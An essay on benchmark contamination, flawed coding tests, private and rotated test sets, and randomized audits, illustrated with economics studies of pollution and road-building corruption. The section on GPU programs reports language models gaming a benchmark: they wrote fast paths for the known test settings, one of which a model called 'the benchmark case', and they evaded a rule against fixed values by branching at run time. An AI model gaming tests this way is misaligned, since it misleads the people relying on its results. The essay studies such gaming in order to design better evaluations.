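*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives unusually direct evidence of contamination in four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, and one reproduced a misspelling from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model's output matched the whole question and its reference answer.

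By that standard, 96% of the programming test HumanEval, 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of the arithmetic test GSM8K had leaked to Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. For DeepSeek's comparable model, the figures were 9%, 0% and 1%. The researchers then recalculated every score with leaked items marked wrong. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5.

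The recalculated scores are too low to serve as estimates of ability, because they give no credit for items that a model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's recalculated score on OpenBookQA is 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the items were still eligible, so it got about 97% of those right. On the eligible GSM8K items it got about 86% right, compared with 91% on the whole test. We can't tell from the old test whether ERNIE had memorised the eligible items without reciting them or was good at such questions.

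New questions can help show whether a model's score depends on having seen the test before. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper presenting a test of Thai law, cites GSM1k, a private test written to match GSM8K, on which several families of models did worse. Another approach is to change familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran 89 software tasks after other researchers had altered their requirements or starting code. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the alterations made the tasks harder.

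### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, and urged other developers to do the same. Each task takes a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to fix the code without seeing the tests that will check the fix. Experts chose the 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates in 2024, to exclude those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) makes two criticisms of the benchmark.

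One complaint is contamination, since the projects, bug reports and original fixes are all on the public web. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how many points any model gained from this.

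The other complaint is flawed tests. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests looked for a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
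- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, which were only those that models often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that solved every other task and failed those 82 would score 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%.

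Contamination raises scores and flawed tests lower them, but the two errors don't cancel out. When a test unfairly requires a particular function name, a competent model that has never seen the fix fails, while a model that remembers the name passes. The top-ranked models have only such tasks left to solve, so differences between their scores reflect memory more than skill. Keeping the tasks private would have prevented memorisation, but it would not have made the tests fairer.

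OpenAI recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a temporary replacement. OpenAI's probes also found contamination there, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

### Programs fitted to the known settings

A hidden test item protects against tuning only if developers, or their software, can't guess it. The clearest evidence comes from Gallego's study of programs for graphics chips, which covers 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each program has to work under many settings, such as different problem sizes or constants in a cryptographic standard.

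1. Start from a simple, correct program.
2. Give a language model the task description, the best program so far and the latest results, and ask for a better program.
3. Run the new program under a few known settings (usually three). Its score is the geometric mean of its speeds, each as a fraction of what the chip could achieve, or zero if any output is wrong.
4. Keep the new program if its score is higher than the old one's, and otherwise keep the old one.
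5. After 10 to 15 rounds, run the final program once under a hidden setting that played no part in the search.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as the language model in 65 completed searches, and nobody had asked them to exploit the test. In 53 of the searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program under the known settings. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain disappeared under the hidden setting or the output was wrong. With so few cases, the plausible range is roughly 20 to 44%.

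Gallego sorted the failures into four kinds. Speeds in the table are multiples of the starting program's speed.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Example | Known settings | Hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code for the known settings and neglected code for the rest | 9 of the 16 | Opus, checking a sum in a cryptographic proof | 8.1 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code in a part that the search never ran | 2 of the 16 | Gemini, looking up values in a table | 36.5 | Wrong output |
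| A method that suits only the statistics of the known data | 3 of the 16 | Gemini, sorting points into groups | 6.9 | 1.02 |
| Special code for a hidden setting that the task description had disclosed | 4 others, which passed | Gemini, computing hashes | 10.4 | 15.7 |

The remaining two of the 16 were harmless. The starting program already ran close to the chip's limit under the hidden setting, so there was no room for improvement.

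In the sum-checking example, all the known settings had degree 2. Opus wrote a separate fast path for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. The task description prohibited fixing such values in advance, so Opus had the program read the value while running and then branch on it. Searching the code for such branches would catch this program but miss others. Another of Opus's programs had no special branch, yet it ran at about a third of its original speed under the hidden setting because its new subroutine overloaded the chip when called more often.

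The benchmark's author mistakenly named the hidden setting in three of the task descriptions, and some models wrote code for it. Their programs passed the final check, so the 30% figure understates how often the search fitted programs to the test.

The original task descriptions had named the hidden setting by mistake, so Gallego tested the effect of removing it. Each of the three models attempted each of the three tasks twice, once with the original description and once with the setting removed. Four of the nine final programs written from the original descriptions contained a special path for the hidden setting. All four special paths disappeared when the description no longer named the setting, which is good evidence that the disclosure caused them.

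The effect on results is less certain. Seven of nine programs passed when the task description disclosed the hidden setting, and eight of nine passed when it didn't. On a task using the cryptographic standard Kyber, GPT-5.5's result under the hidden setting fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times without disclosure. But Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus's went from wrong output to 2.29. Each model ran only one search per condition, so GPT-5.5's fall could easily be chance.

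### Hidden values that anyone could list

GPT-5.5 still wrote code for one hidden setting, a hash width of 32 bytes, after the disclosure was removed. That width comes from a public standard, so the model could include it anyway. In this case the program performed well at every width it covered, and the result was genuine. But the hidden setting tested only whether the model had learned the standard.

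Gallego concludes that a hidden probe is informative only if its possible values cannot be listed in advance. If an organiser draws the hidden value at random and no value has a probability above *p*, a program with special branches for *L* values has at most an *L* × *p* chance of covering it. Three branches are enough to cover a value chosen from three well-known constants, but ten branches have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering a problem size drawn from 100,000 roughly equally likely sizes.

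Gallego also proved a bound for a search that reuses *N* randomly drawn settings. If special code can change the result under a setting by at most σ, then recognising individual values can inflate the average score by at most

2σ*L*√(*p*/*N*)

With 2,048 settings, 128 guesses and *p* = 1/100,000, this is 0.018σ. When the settings came from a short list, simulated attacks of the same size achieved about 0.14σ.

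The rule also applies to ordinary tests. A private quiz on capital cities protects very little, because anyone can list every country. But the rule protects only against programs that recognise particular values, not against methods that depend on a general feature of the known data. The program for sorting points into groups used such a method, and it failed because the hidden data had a different statistical pattern. An organiser can find such weaknesses only by testing on data of a different kind.

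### Saturation in public and private tests

If privacy protects a test, one might expect private tests to stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 language benchmarks and found no clear difference between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the expected noise in that gap:

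saturation = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / noise)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the noise. It was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated.

Only four of the 60 tests compared were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Four cases are too few to reject the idea that public tests saturate faster, though Akhtar and colleagues say their result rejects it.

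The researchers also calculated the noise in an unusual way. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with *n* items as if it had only √*n*. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Their formula gives noise of 3.4 points and a saturation of 0.92, which they class as "very high". The usual formula gives 0.7 points and about 0.14, which is "low" on the same scale. Changing how the noise was calculated left the benchmarks in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

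Even a large and precise version of this study would be weak evidence on whether privacy prevents inflated scores. A private test with no leaks will saturate if several companies' models master the task, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can reflect progress. Contamination can also make a test look less saturated. Before *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* removed credit for leaked items, ERNIE led the other three models by more than five points, so the leak had spread the scores out. The study does support the more modest conclusion that an organiser who hides the items should still expect to need harder ones.

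### Three ways to rotate

Rotating test items limits how long a model can benefit from a leak or from tuning to the test. The simplest rule is to retire items after a set amount of exposure, such as a fixed number of reported scores. NitiBench+ divides 1,670 items into a test set that is never published, a released set for developers, and a reserve of 672 items that will replace the test set if it leaks. It also uses the released set to detect contamination. Thirteen models' scores on the test and released sets differed by at most 0.16 points, so a new model that does much better on the released items has probably trained on them.

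Another approach is to test a model only on items written after its training data end. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The method depends on knowing when the training data end, which usually means trusting the developer. Each item is also useful only briefly, because next year's models may train on it, and a model that can search the web may find the answer sooner.

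The third approach replaces only part of the test at a time, so consecutive versions share some items, called anchor items. These allow scores to be compared across versions, which is not possible when the whole test is replaced.

Stanford AIMS Lab points out in a chapter that publishing each retired test set teaches developers more about the test's design, and that a new set from the same source has the same bias. The lab recommends that organisers look for gaps, for instance through users' reports of failures the test missed, and write new items to fill them.

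Rotation doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly, but Akhtar and colleagues found that its top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another. Those scores may be uncorrupted, but they are too close together to show which model is best.

### When a harder test looks like a worse model

Suppose an organiser publishes a 500-item test in January and a new version in July. A company's Model A scores 70% on the January version, and its successor, Model B, scores 64% on the July version. The company's models appear to have got worse.

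The two versions share 100 anchor items, which the organiser has never published. The results in detail are:

| | Anchor items (100) | Other items (400) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, January | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B, July | 73% | 62% | 64% |

Model B did slightly better than model A on the questions both answered. Its total is lower because the new questions are harder.

Test designers estimate how much harder with a model that treats ability and difficulty as separate quantities. In the simplest version, named after Georg Rasch, the chance that a candidate with ability *a* correctly answers an item of difficulty *d* is

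1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that such models, developed for human exams, also fit AI test results well. The formula sets the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equal to ability minus difficulty. Model B's odds are 73 to 27 on the anchors, a logarithm of about 0.99, and 62 to 38 on the new items, a logarithm of about 0.49. The new items are therefore about 0.5 units harder than the anchors. With that adjustment, model A would have scored about 61% on the July version, three points below model B.

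A hundred anchors are too few to be confident about those three points, because the standard error of the difference on the anchors would be about 6 points if the models' errors were independent. In practice, an organiser would estimate the difficulty of the new items from many models' answers, then use all 500 items to estimate each model's ability.

The method depends on the anchors staying secret, and they are the items that have been in use longest. Suppose model B is no better than model A and the July items are no harder than January's, but the anchors have leaked, so model B gets 90% of them right and 70% of the new items. The calculation would overestimate the difficulty of the new items and put model B's score on the whole January test at 90%. Organisers can watch for individual anchors that suddenly become easier than the others, but this fails if all the anchors leak together.

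Organisers of AI tests can check whether a new version of a test is harder by running the same old model, one with public weights, on every version. Exams for people lack this safeguard. The old model doesn't change, so any fall in its score comes from the questions. But questions that are harder for an old model may be no harder for new ones.

### Exposure control in exams for people

Designers of computerized exams faced these problems decades ago. An adaptive exam chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, which saves time because very easy or very hard questions reveal little. But the software tends to choose the same informative questions repeatedly, and candidates can pass them on to others. In 1994 the coaching company Kaplan sent about 20 employees to take the computerized GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, and they remembered many of the questions. Educational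 Testing Service, which ran the exam, temporarily suspended the computerized version and sued Kaplan.

Exposure control limits how often each question appears. In a method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, the designers set a maximum share of candidates who see any one question, such as 20%. If the software would choose a question for 60% of candidates, it uses that question with a probability of one in three and otherwise moves on to the next-best question. The designers find these probabilities by simulation, because every skipped question sends more candidates to other questions. The exam becomes slightly less precise and needs a larger pool of questions.

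The College Board, which runs the SAT for US college applicants, keeps its questions confidential and supervises its exam rooms. Truong and colleagues note that human candidates remember and pass on only a little, whereas an AI company receives the full text of every question. Showing each question to at most 20% of candidates would therefore protect an AI test much less. Suppose an organiser has 5,000 questions and draws 500 at random for each evaluation. A company that logs them will have seen about 41% of the pool after five evaluations and 65% after ten. The organiser needs to limit how much of the pool each company receives and retire questions as companies approach that limit.

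### The price of secrecy

The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified could find its faulty tests because they could read them. Outsiders can't do this with a private test. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point, and its developer may never learn why. A single undetected error can affect many scores, as an incident in US school testing shows. New York passed a law in 1979 requiring test makers to release used admissions questions. In 1981 a Florida student, Daniel Lowen, showed that the official answer to a geometry question on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, was wrong, and the test's makers raised about 240,000 scores.

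Keeping a test set secret prevents researchers from repeating an evaluation, studying models' mistakes, or judging whether the questions measure what they are meant to. The public has to trust the organiser, which may also do business with the companies it tests.

Truong and colleagues propose that test organisers keep questions, answers and scoring thresholds private, but make the design public by explaining what the test measures and publishing evidence that it does so. The College Board comes close to this by publishing specifications and studies of how well SAT scores predict college grades. NIST, the US standards agency, tests face recognition software on photographs it keeps secret, and publishes its methods and detailed results.

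A Stanford AIMS Lab chapter proposes keeping more of the test secret. The organiser would publish a definition of the ability being tested and some practice tests, but not the source or mix of the real questions. If a model does much worse on the private test than its practice scores predict, its developer has probably trained for the practice tests. The chapter describes this as an aspiration rather than a finished method, because nobody can yet guarantee how well scores on one test should predict scores on another. The secrecy also makes the private test harder to criticise, because outsiders can't object to a mix of questions they don't know. For a test that regulators rely on, a public design seems better, since a developer who prepares for a well-chosen range of questions is doing what the regulator wants.

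Organisers can also protect the test content they do release. OpenAI recommends putting passwords on files and including canary strings, which are unique character sequences that developers can use to filter test files out of their training data. A model that can complete such a string has probably trained on the file. Canary strings help prevent accidental training on test files, but a developer can get around them by deleting the string.

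*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) mentions a design by Ishida and colleagues. The organiser writes questions with several acceptable answers and randomly chooses one of them as the official answer. With two acceptable answers, even a perfect model should match the official answer only half the time. On 500 such questions, a score of 57% would be three standard errors above that limit and a strong sign that the answer key had leaked. The organiser can therefore publish the questions and the full method, but estimates of ability become less precise. A model that can solve 90% of the questions would score about 45%, and an estimate of its ability based on that score would have about three times as much noise as one from an ordinary test.

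Once an organiser has retired a private test set, it can publish the questions, the answers and every model's response to each item. Outsiders can then look for errors, for example by checking items that strong models tend to miss and weak ones get right, and the organiser can correct old scores. Publishing the responses while the set is still in use would be a mistake, because developers could see which answers to change.

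### Conditions for private and rotated tests

The organiser has to control every copy of a private test, including those held by question writers and contractors and those on the computers that run the models. The items must not come from public material, unlike the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or from a set of possibilities so small that someone could guess them. The test also needs a limit on the number of queries. Because the public can't check the items and the answer key, reviewers independent of both the organiser and the developers should do so before the test is first used.

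A rotated test needs a steady supply of new items, which is expensive when experts have to write and check each one. The organiser should set the rule for retiring a set in advance, or it could replace a set whenever the results are inconvenient. To compare scores across versions, the organiser also needs secret items shared between them or an old model preserved to run on each new version. Each version needs enough items to measure the differences that matter. If it has so few that noise hides them, an old test with a small known leak may be more informative.

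## Randomized audits

By closely checking a few randomly chosen cases, an auditor can estimate how often things go wrong among all cases, including those nobody checked. Random audits can also deter misconduct, because people can't tell which of their cases the auditor will draw. An audit can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly.

### Estimation and deterrence

If an auditor draws *n* cases at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If a share *p* of all cases are failures, the chance of drawing *n* good cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*. So 300 clean checks put the failure rate below 1%, but it takes 30,000 to put it below 1 in 10,000. If the auditor checks only a small part of the cases, the total number hardly matters, so 300 clean checks give nearly the same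 bound for a million cases as for 10,000.

The rule works only if the cases are chosen at random. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audits the air pollution records of local agencies. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) describes an audit in the San Francisco Bay Area that examined about 20 data points. The local agency would have entered about 446,000 over the same three years for fine particles alone. The main problem is that EPA guidance tells auditors to pick a few "critical" points, and no formula can estimate the error rate in the rest from a handpicked sample. The Inspector General objects that the audit covered almost none of the data, but the small share matters less, since 300 clean points drawn at random would have put the error rate below 1%.

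Deterrence depends on a different calculation. Someone who weighs costs and benefits will behave if

chance of audit × penalty > gain from misbehaving

This assumes that an audit always detects misbehaviour. Suppose a company gains $10,000 each time it skips a safety step, and the penalty is $200,000. The chance of an audit then has to exceed 5% to make skipping the step unprofitable on average. The table compares two audit schemes under these conditions.

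| | 300 audits of 10,000 cases | 20 audits of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of audit for each case | 3% | 20% |
| Expected penalty for each skipped step | $6,000 | $40,000 |
| Deters the company | No | Yes |
| Highest failure rate compatible with a clean result | 1% | 12% |

The quality of an estimate depends mainly on the number of checks, while deterrence depends on the fraction of cases checked. The larger scheme therefore gives a good estimate but doesn't deter, and the smaller one does the reverse. Auditors who miss failures make both estimation and deterrence harder. If an auditor notices only half the failures, the bound rises to 6/*n*, and the chance of audit needed for deterrence doubles.

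When selection alone has distorted an indicator, audits are useful for estimation rather than deterrence, because the threat of an audit would not have changed the scores of the 25 equal models in the first section. A random audit of the winner would show a buyer roughly how much of its score was luck.

Audits can also change which variants survive, if someone discards those that fail. Suppose a variant that exploits a quirk of the test multiplies 5% faster per round than honest variants, and audits remove it with probability *q* per round. Relative to the honest variants, its numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − *q*) each round, so it dies out if *q* is more than about 4.8%. Below that threshold, audits only slow its spread. This resembles the deterrence condition, with reproductive advantage in place of gain, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether cheating is worthwhile.

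When an organisation responds to incentives, most of an audit's benefit comes from deterrence, so the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty matter more than the precision of the result. Randomness still protects the estimate, because an organisation that can predict an audit may behave well only while it lasts.

### When to announce the test

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks when examiners should announce what they will test, using speeding as a metaphor. Suppose a road is *Z* miles long and the police have *G* patrols, each of which can watch one mile. A driver gains *V* by speeding on a mile and pays a fine *K* if a patrol is watching that mile.

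- If the police keep the locations secret, each mile has a *G*/*Z* chance of a patrol. Drivers obey the limit everywhere if *K* × *G*/*Z* is greater than *V*, and otherwise speed everywhere.
- If the police announce the locations, drivers obey the limit on the *G* patrolled miles, provided that *K* is greater than *V*, and speed on all the others.

When 10 patrols each cover one mile of a 100-mile road and the fine is $200, drivers who don't know the patrols' locations face an expected fine of $20 for each mile they speed. If they gain $10 a mile by speeding, they will obey on all 100 miles, whereas they would obey on only the 10 patrolled miles if the locations were announced. If they gain $30 a mile, they will speed on the whole road if the locations are secret, but obey on the 10 patrolled miles if the locations are announced.

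The same reasoning applies to an exam that covers 10 of 100 topics. If the topics are secret, students who learn easily study all 100, and students who find learning hard study none. If the examiner announces the 10 topics, both groups study only those. Secrecy therefore produces more total learning if more than 10% of the students learn easily, but the others learn nothing. Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test requires.

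The simple version of the model assumes that everyone knows the odds and responds only to the expected penalty, and that the examiner can't increase the penalty or the number of checks. If the examiner could raise the penalty enough, keeping the topics secret would always be the better choice. The model also assumes that all topics are equally valuable and that learning one doesn't help with another. It covers only how people behave, not how well the exam measures what they know. An announced exam on 10 topics gives no estimate of what students know about the other 90.

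Police can also take a middle course by announcing which miles they will patrol, but not where on those miles the patrols will be. When drivers gain $30 a mile, a $200 fine deters them only if the chance of a patrol is above 15%. Ten patrols are too few to achieve that over 100 miles, but enough over 66, so drivers obey on all 66 announced miles. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that concentrating surveillance like this, in randomly chosen periods, can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

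### Road projects in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of the threat of audits in 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present the results at an open village meeting.

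To measure theft independently, engineers dug ten holes at random places in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always disappears during construction, so the team also built four short roads without theft to measure the normal loss.

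In the villages without the audit threat, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.058). When Olken included related structures such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points and the statistical evidence was stronger. However, one method of analysis reduced the estimated effect on roads alone to 4.8 points.

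The improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from corrections by the auditors. Olken found no significant difference between villages audited both during and after construction and those audited only after the engineers had taken their measurements. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* adds that the audits came from an agency often considered corrupt, so even imperfect auditors can deter corruption.

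The villages that the government would audit were chosen at random, but they then knew for certain that an audit was coming. The experiment is therefore good evidence that raising the chance of an audit reduces theft, but it doesn't test unpredictability or show how well a 20% or 50% chance of an audit would have worked.

A fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because a serious penalty was much less likely than an audit. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were faults of procedure, such as missing receipts, which don't prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. The threat of an audit worked best where a village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the spending was missing in those villages.

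The audits also made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road; the average for all households was 30%. The auditors checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. Olken leans towards seeing the hiring of relatives as a substitute form of corruption, though officials may have wanted workers they could trust.

Audits may also displace other checks. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that encouraging villagers to monitor the project reduced missing spending only where there was no audit.

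### Air monitors with a published calendar

Many US air monitoring stations have measured particle pollution on only one day in six, following a calendar that the EPA published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution in the areas around 1,193 such stations was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. In counties where pollution had exceeded the annual legal limit in the previous month, the difference was more than 7%.

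Weather and working life don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule. Zou also found no gap around stations that measured every day. When 490 of the one-day-in-six stations closed, the gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days, not moving it to other days.

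Predictability and the legal penalty for counties that exceeded the limit together produced the effect. Zou found no gap around stations that measured toxic pollutants with no such limit, although these stations mostly followed the same calendar. Local governments seem to have taken part. They were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings, which ask people to reduce pollution, for instance by driving less.

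A random choice of days would give an unbiased estimate if nobody could anticipate it. However, a technician has to collect each filter from the station, which makes short-notice sampling difficult. Local agencies also need to know the dates and might share them with polluters. Zou therefore favours more frequent or continuous measurement. In the EPA's 1993 estimates, a station cost about $21,000 a year if it measured every sixth day and $41,000 if it measured daily.

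The EPA Office of Inspector General's 2025 evaluation reached somewhat different results with later data, from 2014 to 2020. At stations scheduled to measure one day in three, it found that pollution was about 9% higher on days without a measurement, whereas Zou had found no significant gap. It also found a 4% gap at daily stations, while its result for one-day-in-six stations was inconclusive. A published calendar can't explain the gap at stations that are supposed to measure every day. Agencies may have scheduled maintenance on days when they expected bad air, or equipment may have failed more often in bad conditions. The Inspector General found no proof of improper behaviour at any station.

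The EPA disputed these findings, saying its own analyses did not support them, but it did not share those analyses. It nevertheless stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024. State and local agencies still receive it, so the change offers little protection if local governments were coordinating the reductions.

### Who chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Normally each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, and this can corrupt the reports through selection alone, even if no auditor lies. Suppose a strict auditor fails 40% of its clients each year, a lenient one fails 5%, and every client that fails goes elsewhere. If both start with equal numbers and gain no new clients, after three years the strict auditor has 22% of its clients left and the lenient one has 86%. The lenient auditor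 then has about 80% of their combined remaining clients.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the normal system for auditing plants' pollution had become largely corrupt. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would cost roughly $800 to do properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but independent teams that rechecked the plants soon after the auditors' visits found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

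In an experiment with 473 plants over two years, the researchers changed four things for about half the plants.

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
3. Independent teams rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between about $700 and $1,050 for each audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

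Under the normal system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from incentives, not just from replacing lenient auditors with strict ones.

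The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the fourth for everyone in the group. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients, and random assignment alone would do little if the fee didn't cover the work. The surprise checks were on the auditors, who arranged their own visits in advance under both systems, so plants could still prepare for them.

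### Random or targeted inspection

Inspectors often have a good idea of who is breaking the rules, and random checks waste much of their time on people who aren't. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment by the same team, which gives the best evidence for this objection. The team worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

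An earlier version of the paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) helps explain why. The plants with extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for violations, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the legal standard. The regulator reserved its costly penalties largely for those plants. For an ordinary violator, more inspections therefore meant a higher chance of a small penalty, and the expected penalty could still be less than the gain from violating the standard.

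When the regulator chose its own targets, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison, but it suggests that a purely random system would waste inspections. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about how much plants polluted, so its targeting could have been much better.

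Targeting alone can't correct that information. If inspectors visit only the plants they suspect, they never learn about violators they don't suspect, and each violation they find seems to confirm that they are looking in the right place. A mixed design solves this problem by giving every plant some chance of inspection and suspected plants a higher one.

Suppose a regulator suspects 1,000 of its 10,000 plants. It inspects a random 50% of the suspected plants and 2% of the others, making 680 inspections in all, and finds 60 violators in the first group and 2 in the second. To estimate the total, it divides each count by the chance of inspection:

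60/0.5 + 2/0.02 = 120 + 100 = 220 violators

The estimated violation rate is 2.2%, although 9.1% of the inspections found a violation. If the regulator had used all 680 inspections on suspected plants, it would have expected to find about 82 violators instead of 62. By finding about 20 fewer, it learned that perhaps 100 violators were outside the group it suspected. That estimate is weak because it rests on two cases, and the plausible range runs from about 12 to 360, but inspecting only suspected plants would have given no estimate. The regulator can look at what those two plants have in common to choose better targets.

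Satellite data can also improve targeting, because polluters and local agencies can't switch satellites off. The EPA Office of Inspector General used such data to screen 877 stations, flagged 173 where air quality was worse on days without station measurements, and recommended that the EPA repeat this screening regularly. Weather or equipment problems could also cause this pattern, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

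### Selecting on audit results

Random audits are less reliable when someone uses the results to choose what to keep. Suppose a developer has 25 versions of a system and asks an auditor to judge each one on a new random sample of cases. The auditor is honest but tends to mistake a confident style for quality. Each version's score is the sum of its true quality, the auditor's bias in favour of its style, and luck in which cases were sampled. Suppose these parts are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 points across versions.

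The total standard deviation is √(4 + 4 + 4), or about 3.5 points, so the best of 25 versions should score about 6.8 points above average. Real quality, the auditor's consistent error, and luck each contribute a third of that, about 2.3 points. If the auditor judges the winner again on a new sample, the luck disappears and the lead falls to about 4.5 points, only half of which is real quality. More samples will make the 4.5-point estimate more precise but won't remove the auditor's error, because it is the same every time.

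Repeated selection makes the bias grow, even if neither the developer nor the auditor intends it. If the developer builds 25 new versions from each winner, with the same variation as before, ten rounds will add about 23 points of real quality and 23 points of style that the auditor mistakes for quality. New cases in each round prevent an adaptivity gap but can't remove the bias, which is a problem of construct validity.

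Using several auditors helps if they have different biases. If four auditors with independent biases judge every version and the developer averages their scores, the standard deviation of the bias falls from 2 points to 1. With the same amount of luck as before, the bias then adds only about 0.7 points to the winner's score. If all four share a liking for confident answers, averaging doesn't reduce that bias.

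The developer can also recheck the auditor, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat, but rechecks reveal only errors that the second auditor doesn't share. The rechecking teams in Gujarat used the same measuring methods as the auditors, so they could catch invented or altered readings but not a fault in the method itself. To find the auditor's bias towards confident answers, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as whether the answers later proved correct. The developer would also have to keep that evidence out of the selection process, or later versions could exploit its weaknesses too.

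### Conditions for a random audit

The auditor needs a complete list of cases before drawing any, and every case must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Otherwise the organisation can protect a bad case by leaving it off the list. If the public has reason to distrust the draw, the auditor can finalise the list first and then choose cases with random numbers that nobody could have known at the time, such as the result of a later public lottery.

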